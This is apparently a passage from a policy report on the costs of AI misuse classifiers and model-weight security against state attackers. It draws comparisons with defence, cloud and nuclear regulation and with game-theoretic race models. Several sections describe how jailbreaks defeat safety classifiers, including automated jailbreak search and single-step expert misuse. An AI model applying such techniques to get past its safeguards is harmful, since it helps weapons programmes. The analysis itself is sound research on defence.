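Most customers never ask about dangerous chemicals or pathogens, so a classifier can often block chemists and biologists while barely changing the average refusal rate. If 1% of requests concerned the protected subjects and all refusals fell among them, an average of 0.05% would mean that the system refused one in 20 of those requests. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Covering more subjects also raised the average. Their improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

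Anthropic accepted far more refusals when it launched Claude Fable 5, blocking almost all biology requests and sending them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5 (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and said access to such models could accelerate those programmes. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while researchers improved the classifiers.

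In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more precise rules. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests, and the company expected it to divert far fewer everyday questions about health and education. But it still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so biologists could not use Fable 5 for professional research or drug development.

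Anthropic justified this safeguard partly by pointing to state weapons programmes. Its main drawback was making the model less useful, rather than the computing power it needed. A classifier that needed less computing power would not solve this, because a vaccine developer and a weapons scientist can ask the same question. Anthropic plans to vet researchers and give those it trusts more access, but a government could get around this by applying through a genuine laboratory with well-qualified staff. The company now says that its models could help state programmes, which weakens the argument that there is little benefit in extending safeguards to states, at least for misuse in biology.

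### Why the test results may not apply to states

A state could put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than these testers did. They spent 1,736 hours on the final system, about one person's working year. For scale, RAND's OC4 class, which describes theft rather than misuse, assumes one hundred specialists. Working 1,800 hours each, they would have 180,000 hours, roughly 100 times as many.

A state's scientists may also need less from the model. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because novices need reliable help with many steps and usually cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. To illustrate the classifiers' effect, they assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a weapons scientist who is stuck on only one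 step would have a 60% chance, so the same classifiers could stop most novices but barely slow the scientist.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, where it normally scored 74%. With two jailbreaks that bypassed the original classifiers, it scored 32% and 49%. The loss of accuracy gives some extra protection against novices, but less against experts who can recognise and correct the mistakes.

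The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports cases of misuse tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, in areas including cyberattacks, state surveillance and biological research. These ties do not prove that a government was responsible. Anthropic said it had shut these operations down, but it can count only the operations it detects.

Attacks are getting faster too. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the automated system the company used to meet its goal for internal jailbreak searches. Anthropic compared the system with human entries in its reward programme on eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programme ran for weeks to months. A state with a capable model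 could probably build something similar, though it would have to keep Anthropic from banning its accounts.

In 2025, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. An attacker who found a new jailbreak every two days might outpace those repairs, unless Anthropic found the same weaknesses first. Anthropic can also search faster now, but it has to fix most of the weaknesses because an attacker needs only one that still works.

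Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to stronger misuse safeguards. If a developer stopped relying on a cheap first stage and had the better classifier read everything, the cost of running the model would rise by roughly 12%, which is less than developers were prepared to consider in 2025. The better classifier cost about a third as much as the single classifier in the table, or half as much as the original pair. The losses from turning away legitimate researchers, and the work of vetting customers and investigating suspicious accounts, are harder to reduce. The fall in computing cost from 23.7% to about 1% is a good reason to doubt that any early estimate of that cost will last, but not to expect these other burdens to fall as quickly.

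### Anthropic's experiments with stronger security

Anthropic has run separate experiments on weight security. In February 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets, set a goal of starting "moonshot" projects to explore unprecedented levels of security. The company chose two in April. In the first, staff would prototype the company's main work on a small scale under extreme security, including isolated networks, and estimate the loss of productivity. In the second, they would develop a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of weights, so that the company would notice if an intruder had altered a model.

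Anthropic planned to finish a preliminary analysis for the first project by 15 May. On 5 May it postponed the deadline to 30 September and moved people to a broad programme of smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. The decision illustrates Karnofsky's concern, because the extreme measures and the ordinary improvements competed for the same resources.

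By October, Anthropic (2026) considered the main parts of both projects broadly complete. For the first project, staff had built prototype environments and run typical workloads in them to measure the effect on productivity. They had also studied the systems that would take longest to change, listed the necessary controls, and begun to introduce some of them. They had not focused on physical security.

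The October update does not give the amount by which the prototype reduced productivity, although most of the work was meant to find this out. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public Roadmap, so it may know more than it has disclosed.

Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is notable progress after its doubts in May, but isolating a model is easier than moving most of a company's research onto an isolated network. The second project also produced a working prototype, and Anthropic now attaches digital signatures to all its internal model traffic. The signatures have already revealed one harmless fault. They could expose tampering but would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

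Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, came too early to assess these results. Anthropic's report covers events up to 15 July, according to the commentator thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic recommends protection against top-tier states for models that can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it thinks its own models could do this as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a strong majority of its broader security improvements by 1 July 2027, so it could have such a model before it finishes these more ordinary improvements.

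## Costs in other industries that face state attackers

AI developers have published few figures for the cost of securing model weights, but US agencies have estimated what roughly comparable rules cost defence contractors and cloud companies, and have recorded how nuclear power plants argued over their own rules. RAND's security-level (SL) scale includes some of these rules. SL3 includes CMMC Level 3, the top level of the US Defense Department's cybersecurity standard for contractors. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest set of rules for cloud services that federal agencies use, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information. Each level also includes many other measures, so the cost of meeting any one of these requirements is only part of the cost of reaching that level.

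### Defence contractors

Level 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the ordinary federal rules for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 3 adds selected measures from a stricter standard. The Department of Defense (2024) created Level 3 to reduce the risk from attackers with great expertise and resources, and it justified the programme partly by citing two years of Russian state hacking against its contractors. RAND nevertheless places these measures at SL3, a level meant for sub-state attackers. A contractor can therefore meet a standard written with states in mind and still be well short of SL4.

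The department estimated what Level 3 would cost each company on top of Level 2.

| Expense | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the extra measures, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Maintaining them, every year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Assessment and yearly confirmations, every three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |

For a larger company, the first three years come to

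$21.1 million + 3 × $4.12 million + $0.04 million ≈ $33.5 million

The three-year total for achieving compliance is less than half of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, and less than 0.1% of the price of a $40 billion data centre. Even if an AI developer had to pay ten times as much, it would be under 1% of the data centre's price. Checking compliance costs about 0.1% of the three-year total.

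The estimate leaves out the Level 2 measures because contractors should have installed them by the end of 2017. Many had not done so consistently, according to the department's inspector general, and a company starting from scratch would have to pay for these measures too. The estimate counts hardware, software and the labour to install and maintain them, but not the work other employees lose because of stricter rules. AI developers complain mostly about that lost work, so the low price does little to address their complaint.

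These figures are also forecasts by the department's own experts. Companies had told the department that its estimates for an earlier version of CMMC were too low, and it raised some of them. The Department of Defense (2025) began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years.

The department dealt with the competition problem by making certification a condition of winning a contract. Contractors that pay for security therefore don't lose work to cheaper rivals that skipped it, and they can try to recover the expense in their bids. Chatbot customers set no such condition. The department also decided to stop relying on companies' self-assessments for its more sensitive work. It could not inspect all of its roughly 220,000 contractors and subcontractors itself, so it left most Level 2 certifications to private assessors and kept Level 3 for government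 staff. A government that wanted to inspect every company building the most capable AI models would not have that problem, because there are only a handful.

### Cloud services

FedRAMP High applies to cloud systems whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm, such as those for law enforcement or health. Agencies choose the level by how much harm a failure would do, not by who might attack, so a certificate is weak evidence that a service could withstand an attack by a state.

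The best available figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. For its report *Cloud Security*, GAO asked 13 cloud providers what they had spent on FedRAMP approval between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totalled about $12.4 million. Federal agencies that sponsored a service through the process estimated their own costs at $12,000 to $706,000. GAO did not report costs separately for FedRAMP High, which made up only 17% of the approvals that major agencies were using.

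Much of the range comes from differences in what the providers counted. One reported about $367,000, which covered only its outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Four of the eight left out labour and contractor support. Companies' claims about the cost of AI security could vary just as widely for the same reason, so a developer's total would be hard to interpret without a breakdown.

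GAO's interviews are more useful for showing where the money went. Several providers had built their services for commercial customers and then had to re-engineer them. Two had to change how they encrypted data, and four had to run some security functions separately for commercial and government customers. Adding SL4 to an existing AI product would probably involve similar expenses, some of which a developer could avoid by designing for SL4 from the start.

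Neither CMMC nor FedRAMP covers classified information, so none of these prices include the guarded and shielded rooms that SL5 requires. The most detailed official estimate is for a component of SL3, the level whose cost AI developers dispute least.

### Nuclear plants and enemy states

Since 1967, US rules have excused nuclear power plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or a person. The Congressional Research Service (2008) traced the exemption to fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

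For other attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to withstand, including their number, weapons, tactics and help from insiders. It resembles the lists of attackers in AI companies' safety policies, except that a regulator writes it and it binds every plant.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC strengthened the threat that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes how the agency decided what to include. Its threat analysts drafted a list from intelligence about terrorist methods and sent it to the industry and others in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, objected that some items were prohibitively expensive to defend against or typical of an enemy state. The analysts revised the list, and the commissioners who run the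 NRC voted on it in April.

| Proposed threat | Industry's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger vehicle bomb | Unlikely, and some sites lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away | Analysts reduced it to the size the industry proposed |
| Several weapons | One would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against, then up to $2 million a year; another would make existing bulletproof shielding obsolete | Analysts dropped some, and the commissioners removed two more |
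| An employee who violently joins the attack | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Analysts kept it, but the commissioners let plants reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |

By its own count, the industry had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since the 2001 attacks, or about $18 million for each of its 65 sites. Defending against the weapon with a published cost estimate would initially have added 5% to 40% to that. The extra staff needed to guard against a violent employee would have cost more than $18 million per site within four years. The industry was therefore objecting to measures with very different costs, and all the estimates were its own. One commissioner told GAO that he had wanted to keep one of the two weapons the commissioners removed because he thought plants could afford to defend against it.

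The evidence for those two weapons was fairly strong. Investigators had found one in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner considered them typical of an enemy state. Another accepted that the danger had grown but wanted staff to assess whether private guards could reasonably be expected to handle it. The commissioners excluded both weapons, and in the same decision asked for a study of the cost of defending against one of them.

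GAO objected that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what was unreasonable to ask of private guards, and had not said whether cost was a criterion. It did not object to their considering cost or feasibility. It also criticised the NRC for having the same staff analyse the intelligence and collect the industry's comments, which created the appearance that the NRC's definition of the threat reflected "what industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against" instead of what terrorists could do. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* went further, claiming that GAO's report detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. GAO had found only an opportunity for influence and the appearance of it.

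In its February 2006 reply, the NRC denied that its decisions were arbitrary. It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and that their votes and written comments explained their reasons well enough. The agency said it had consulted the industry while still analysing the threat because it needed to act quickly after the attacks, and that it had since returned to doing the two in sequence. NRC officials also told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections.

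An AI company that writes its own list of attackers has an even greater conflict of interest, because the people who would pay for the defence also decide whom to defend against. GAO's remedy would still work inside a company. One team could describe what attackers can do, and another could decide which attackers to exclude and publish its reason for each exclusion.

### What followed

GAO later recorded that the NRC had implemented its recommendations. The threat analysts would give senior managers an initial assessment, and a different branch would then make the first evaluation of the industry's comments. In March 2007, the NRC published a rule that explicitly added cyberattacks to the design basis threat. It also clarified that the 1967 exemption was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

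That clarification emphasized what an attack requires rather than who is behind it. RAND's scale and much of ASL-3 take a similar approach. What an attack requires is a better basis for an exclusion than the attacker's nationality, because a company under attack often cannot tell whether it faces a government or a criminal gang.

The US Department of Energy required its own sites where sabotage could release radiation to defend against a stronger threat, including weapons the NRC had left out. Both agencies had used similar intelligence about the size of terrorist groups. GAO did not say why their requirements differed, but the comparison suggests that "reasonable" depends partly on who has to provide the defence. Both agencies required stronger protection for material that could be used in a nuclear weapon, because its theft could do far more harm. AI companies follow the same principle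 when they tie safeguards to a model's capabilities.

The design basis threat also limits what the NRC learns from its tests. The agency stages mock attacks on every plant, and these have exposed weaknesses. In one exercise, the attackers destroyed three of four targets, after which the plant added locks to slow intruders and moved its guards. But the mock attackers could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was essentially limited to attacks similar to that threat. If an AI developer excludes states from its tests as well as its commitments, it will not find out how far its defences fall short against them, or whether a cheap change would help. By 2006, the NRC had approved a partial solution that let plants volunteer for a harder mock attack if they clearly won their first two. An AI developer could similarly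 hire a team to imitate a state attacker without promising to stop a real one.

The argument about cost has continued, even though every plant must follow the same rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would save the industry an estimated $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Some of that would come from changes to drug testing and limits on working hours, so the total doesn't measure the cost of defending against attackers. In the commission's press release, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, chairman Ho Nieh argued that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

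Edwin Lyman disagreed in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*. He accused the NRC of accepting that terrorists could cause disasters worse than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and said local police could not replace trained private guards. The group did welcome stronger protection against theft of certain nuclear fuels.

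This long dispute is evidence that companies object to security for reasons beyond the fear that competitors will skip it. A rule shared by all nuclear operators does not remove competition entirely, because they also compete with other kinds of power station. Still, an industry-wide requirement for SL4 would probably not end AI developers' complaints about expense.

### Where the comparison fails

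The nuclear exemption leaves defence against foreign military attack to the government, which has armed forces for that purpose. The NRC also works with aviation authorities on the threat of attack from the air. The exclusions in Anthropic's and Google's policies do not rest on a similar division of labour. An air force can intercept a plane before it reaches a reactor, but to stop hackers from reaching a developer's weights, a government would need access to the company's systems or would have to help secure them in advance.

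AI developers also have less time to adapt. The NRC gave nuclear plants 18 months to prepare for the threat it defined in April 2003, and its commissioners expected to add no major security requirements for a while afterwards. A CMMC certificate lasts three years. Leading AI developers may release several models in that time and rebuild much of the software around them, so they would have to repeat some security work that a power plant does once.

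Unlike defense contractors and nuclear plants, AI developers serve the public directly from the asset they are protecting, and this may be the most expensive difference. A contractor can keep its sensitive files on a small, separate network restricted to certain employees, and CMMC allows it to certify only that network. A nuclear plant can sell electricity without giving customers access to the reactor. Official estimates for contractors therefore leave out the cost of protecting something the public uses constantly.

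## Models of acting alone under competition

Rules for defence contractors and nuclear plants apply to every company in the industry. Without such a rule, an AI developer that defends its model against states would be acting alone, and some people argue that this would achieve little or even make the world more dangerous. Nobody can test the claim by experiment, but simple models of competition show what would have to be true for it to hold.

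### The steps of the argument

The claim that acting alone does harm has three steps, and each needs its own premise.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Stronger protection slows the careful developer | The developer cannot avoid the delay by spending more money |
| A less careful developer takes the lead | That developer is close behind and does not slow down too |
| Overall risk rises | The leader's carefulness matters more than the thefts that stronger protection would have prevented |

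The argument's first step is weak when applied to misuse safeguards, because classifiers are now cheap to run and do little to slow a developer's researchers. The argument therefore applies mainly to weight security.

The milder claim, that acting alone does little good, depends only on reasoning about marginal risk. Anthropic's definition of that reasoning refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so it treats competitors' behaviour as fixed.

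### Three equally dangerous models

As an illustration, suppose that three developers hold equally dangerous models. Each has a 50% chance of losing its model to a thief, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

If one developer cuts its own chance to 10%, the result is

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 77.5%

That developer has cut its own risk by four-fifths, but the overall chance of theft falls by only 10 percentage points. Its effort matters only when thieves fail at both of the other companies, which happens a quarter of the time.

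| Developers with strong protection | Chance of at least one theft | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | |
| One | 77.5% | 10 points |
| Two | 59.5% | 18 points |
| All three | 27.1% | 32.4 points |

Each developer that joins lowers the risk by more than the one before, so marginal risk reasoning understates the benefit of protection when every developer uses it. Each of the three companies could honestly report that its own protection would lower the risk by 10 points. Those reductions add up to 30 points, but together the companies would lower the risk by 60.4, so about half of the benefit would appear in nobody's analysis.

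The calculation also treats one theft as just as bad as three. If the harm grows with each theft, acting alone looks somewhat better, since the expected number of stolen models falls from 1.5 to 1.1.

The answer changes if one model is far ahead. If only the careful developer's model has the dangerous capability, protecting it lowers the chance of a harmful theft from 50% to 10%, whatever the other two companies do. If only a careless developer's model has the capability, the careful developer doesn't reduce that chance by protecting its own model.

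The result also changes if one attacker targets all three companies with the same methods. Suppose this attacker has a 50% chance of being able to defeat ordinary protection everywhere and a 50% chance of being able to defeat it nowhere. If only one company strengthens its protection, the chance of at least one theft stays at 50%, because the attacker can take another company's model. If all three do, the chance falls to 10%. The same is true for an attacker that can carry out only one major operation and picks the weakest target.

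Misuse is like this last case. If one company's model refuses a government scientist's request, the scientist can open an account with another company within minutes, so one developer's safeguards achieve little while equally capable models are available elsewhere.

### A model of a race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the later steps of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

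A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

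s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. If skill matters more than cutting corners, so that μ is large, teams can afford to be careful.

When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader therefore uses its lead to take precautions, and takes almost none when that lead is very small.

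The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this example, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, adding teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

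The model supports the idea that close competition erodes safety, but it gives less support to the claim that one team's extra care does harm. Suppose all teams are equally careful, and then one becomes more careful while the others carry on as before. The outcome is safer if that team wins and as risky as it would have been anyway if another team wins, so the overall risk cannot rise.

When a team adds precautions, the overall chance of disaster can rise only if its rivals were less careful to begin with. Suppose a careful team has a safety level of 0.8, its rivals have 0.5, and it wins half the time. The chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 35%. If the team raises its safety level to 0.9 and now wins only a third of the time, the chance of disaster rises to about 36.7%. If it still wins 40% of the time, the chance falls to 34%. Whether the added precaution increases the risk therefore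 depends on how much it reduces the team's chance of winning.

The model is only loosely comparable to weight security. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a state can steal weights from a developer in second place. The model also has only one race, so teams cannot watch one another and respond.

### Models in which rivals respond

More recent models let developers react to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies during the period when AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

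Gan asked how much a month's delay would have to reduce risk before a company accepted it. He measured risk as cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where e is now the mathematical constant. A company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none would lose ground to a competitor.

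In the main scenario, the companies race through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is a judgement, so the comparisons are more useful than the absolute figures.

Gan also calculated what happens if only one company holds back.

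| Share of computing power the restrained company spends on capability research | Rivals' response (from 50%) | Chance of catastrophe if one company holds back | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Gan emphasises that one company acting alone achieves only 27–30% of what a common rule would, which supports the claim that acting alone does much less good than acting together. But the risk still falls by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the company's rivals slow down too. With a smaller prize, however, rivals can respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

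Companies can also undo part of a safety improvement that they all make. When Gan required all three to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they raced faster, and the risk fell only to 53.6%. He therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would slow the race. This voluntary agreement, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

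Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint without a binding rule. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

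The outcome depends on the effective hazard λ, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or joint restraint |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Joint restraint, but not unconditional racing |

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, which is between them, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced. It therefore prefers to race, even though both firms would earn more if they held back together. Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the lead it gives up.

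Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models. If rivals see a firm's progress only after L months, the firm can build a lead equal to L × (1 − g) months of full-speed work by racing secretly. With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, the lead is three months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour revealing internal progress early, for example through outside evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues found that information had the opposite effect because teams in their model chose only once, so a team could not reward a rival for holding back but could still use what it learned about the rival to cut corners.

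Neither 2026 model includes a developer that is less careful than the others, so neither can be used to test the final step of the argument. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the same limitation, since its two players are identical and learn about safety at the same fixed rate. All three works concern disasters caused by developing AI too fast, and none includes theft.

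Experiments with people give some support to the idea that competition makes people less cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game of this kind that Domingos and Han developed. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end.

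A careful developer that falls behind might therefore come under pressure to drop its other precautions. But its slowing down could also ease the pressure on competitors that had been trailing it. In the game, a player's unsafe moves endanger only that player's own winnings. This leaves out the main problem with theft, which is that much of the harm falls on other people. A developer so has even less reason to be careful about security than a player has to avoid unsafe moves.

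### When security protects a lead

The argument that protection costs a developer its lead leaves out that a theft can cost it the lead too. A rough test is whether

Δp × L > s × D

where Δp is the fall in the probability of theft, L is the lead in months, s is the fraction by which security slows the developer, and D is how many months the slowdown lasts.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead and stronger security lowers the chance of theft from 50% to 10%. The expected gain is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months. Over 18 months, a 10% slowdown loses 1.8 months, which is less than the gain, but a 20% slowdown loses 3.6 months, which is more. The break-even slowdown is about 13%.

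Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, made training take 10–13% longer in Asad and Grunseid's tests, meaning it ran about 9–12% slower. That slowdown alone would fall just within the limit. But training is only part of AI research, and SL4 includes many other measures that could slow researchers down.

If a government steals the weights, the developer may lose its lead over that government, but not over a competitor that has stolen nothing. Relative to that competitor, the 10% slowdown sets the developer back the full 1.8 months, and the added security brings no benefit. A company that worries mainly about other American developers would therefore see stronger security as a loss, even if it helps keep the United States ahead of a foreign state.

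This test depends on the developer's lead over the likely thief. Amodei's remark that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart does not establish how large that lead is. If it were three months, the same security would gain only 1.2 months, less than the time lost to even the 10% slowdown. The formula also assumes that a theft wipes out the whole lead. It would overstate the gain if the thief lacked the chips to run the model or the know-how to improve it, and understate the gain if the thief could also steal each new model.

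A secure lead also gives a developer more freedom to be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A developer that expects a state to copy its weights cannot count on its lead, and may see little point in slowing down to make a model safer. Security measures that delay the developer now could therefore let it pause later with less risk to its lead.

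### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would rather stop together than race each other. Karnofsky does not think AI development fits this description, because he expects some competitors to welcome a pause by Anthropic, which would energise them and probably help them raise money and hire staff.

This alone does not rule out the comparison, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also takes advantage of a rival that stops. The comparison would fail if some companies preferred racing to a pause that bound everyone. A company that is behind might prefer racing if it thought a pause would keep it behind, or if it did not believe the dangers were serious. Karnofsky's wider view, that better coordination would not solve the problem, requires some companies to have this preference.

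The three-developer example shows that the type of game can depend on cost. Suppose that a theft from any developer would cause each developer the same loss.

| Cost of strong protection, as a share of that loss | What each developer prefers | What would bring about protection |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | To protect its model whatever the others do | Nothing further |
| 10% to 32.4% | To protect its model if both of the others do, but not alone | Assurance that the others will |
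| 32.4% to 60.4% | To leave its model unprotected, though all would gain if all protected theirs | Enforcement, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 60.4% | No protection, even if everyone had to provide it | Rules imposed against the companies' wishes |

Only the third row is a prisoner's dilemma. The second is an assurance game, in which companies need to trust one another but don't need anyone to punish them. Karnofsky seems to have the fourth row in mind for some competitors. Companies can also be in different rows, because one that cares less about a theft will find the same protection less worth its cost. Cheaper safeguards could move companies from the third row to the second, where they need trust but not enforcement.

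GovAI considers the collective action problem real and suggests that a pause by Anthropic could have helped solve it, by showing that the company took the danger seriously and prompting others to act. Karnofsky expects outsiders to dismiss such a pause as a false alarm. Fudenberg and Koh show that both outcomes are possible in principle, since racing and restraint can each be stable at the same level of danger, depending on what the companies expect of one another.

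The strongest recent evidence against Karnofsky's pessimism is that competitors have said they want to slow down. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Companies that preferred a joint slowdown to a race would be expected to agree, but a company that hoped others would slow down first would also have reason to, since agreeing in public is easy. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing limits.

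### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic replaced its escape clause with three promises, each of which depends on what the company knows about its competitors. The first two concern highly capable models, which it defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, such a model and is clearly ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
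| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model is well protected | Strong evidence about all of them | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence, and a comparable or lower cost for Anthropic | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The commitments fit the models fairly well. The reasoning behind the first is that a clear leader faces little marginal risk from others and has time to spend on safety. The second suits an assurance game, where a company will protect its model if it knows the others are protecting theirs. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company gains by breaking its promise after the others have kept theirs.

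The most difficult case falls between the first two rows. Suppose Anthropic is level with three competitors, two well protected and one careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is well protected. In the earlier example, the last developer to improve its protection achieves the most, and every other developer's effort is worth less until that developer does. A single careless company can therefore release Anthropic from its second promise and also reduce what Anthropic could achieve alone.

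The commitments also depend on information that companies usually keep secret. Anthropic accepts that it will often be unable to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Karnofsky expects little benefit or harm from these commitments as written, and sees them mainly as a signal of what the company intends. Outside audits of competitors' security would make the second commitment more meaningful, because Anthropic could then tell whether its conditions had been met. Without audits, two companies with excellent security could still doubt each other's.

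### Why a credible regime lowers the requirement

Anthropic's recommendations leave members of a credible safety regime off the list of attackers a developer must keep out. One justification is that members have less reason to steal model weights. Stolen weights are of little use to a state that wants to win a race if the regime's rules prevent it from using them to race ahead, and the state could lose the other members' cooperation if caught. In the inequality from the first section, both the chance of an attack and the harm H would fall, so a given safeguard would prevent less harm for the same cost.

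The security level developers need depends on the most capable attacker that remains outside, not on the number of attackers. Suppose two governments can mount OC5 operations. If one joins, developers still need SL5 to keep out the other. If both join and the strongest remaining attacker is at OC4, SL4 could be enough. Criminal gangs and terrorists would never join, so developers would still need protection against sub-state attackers.

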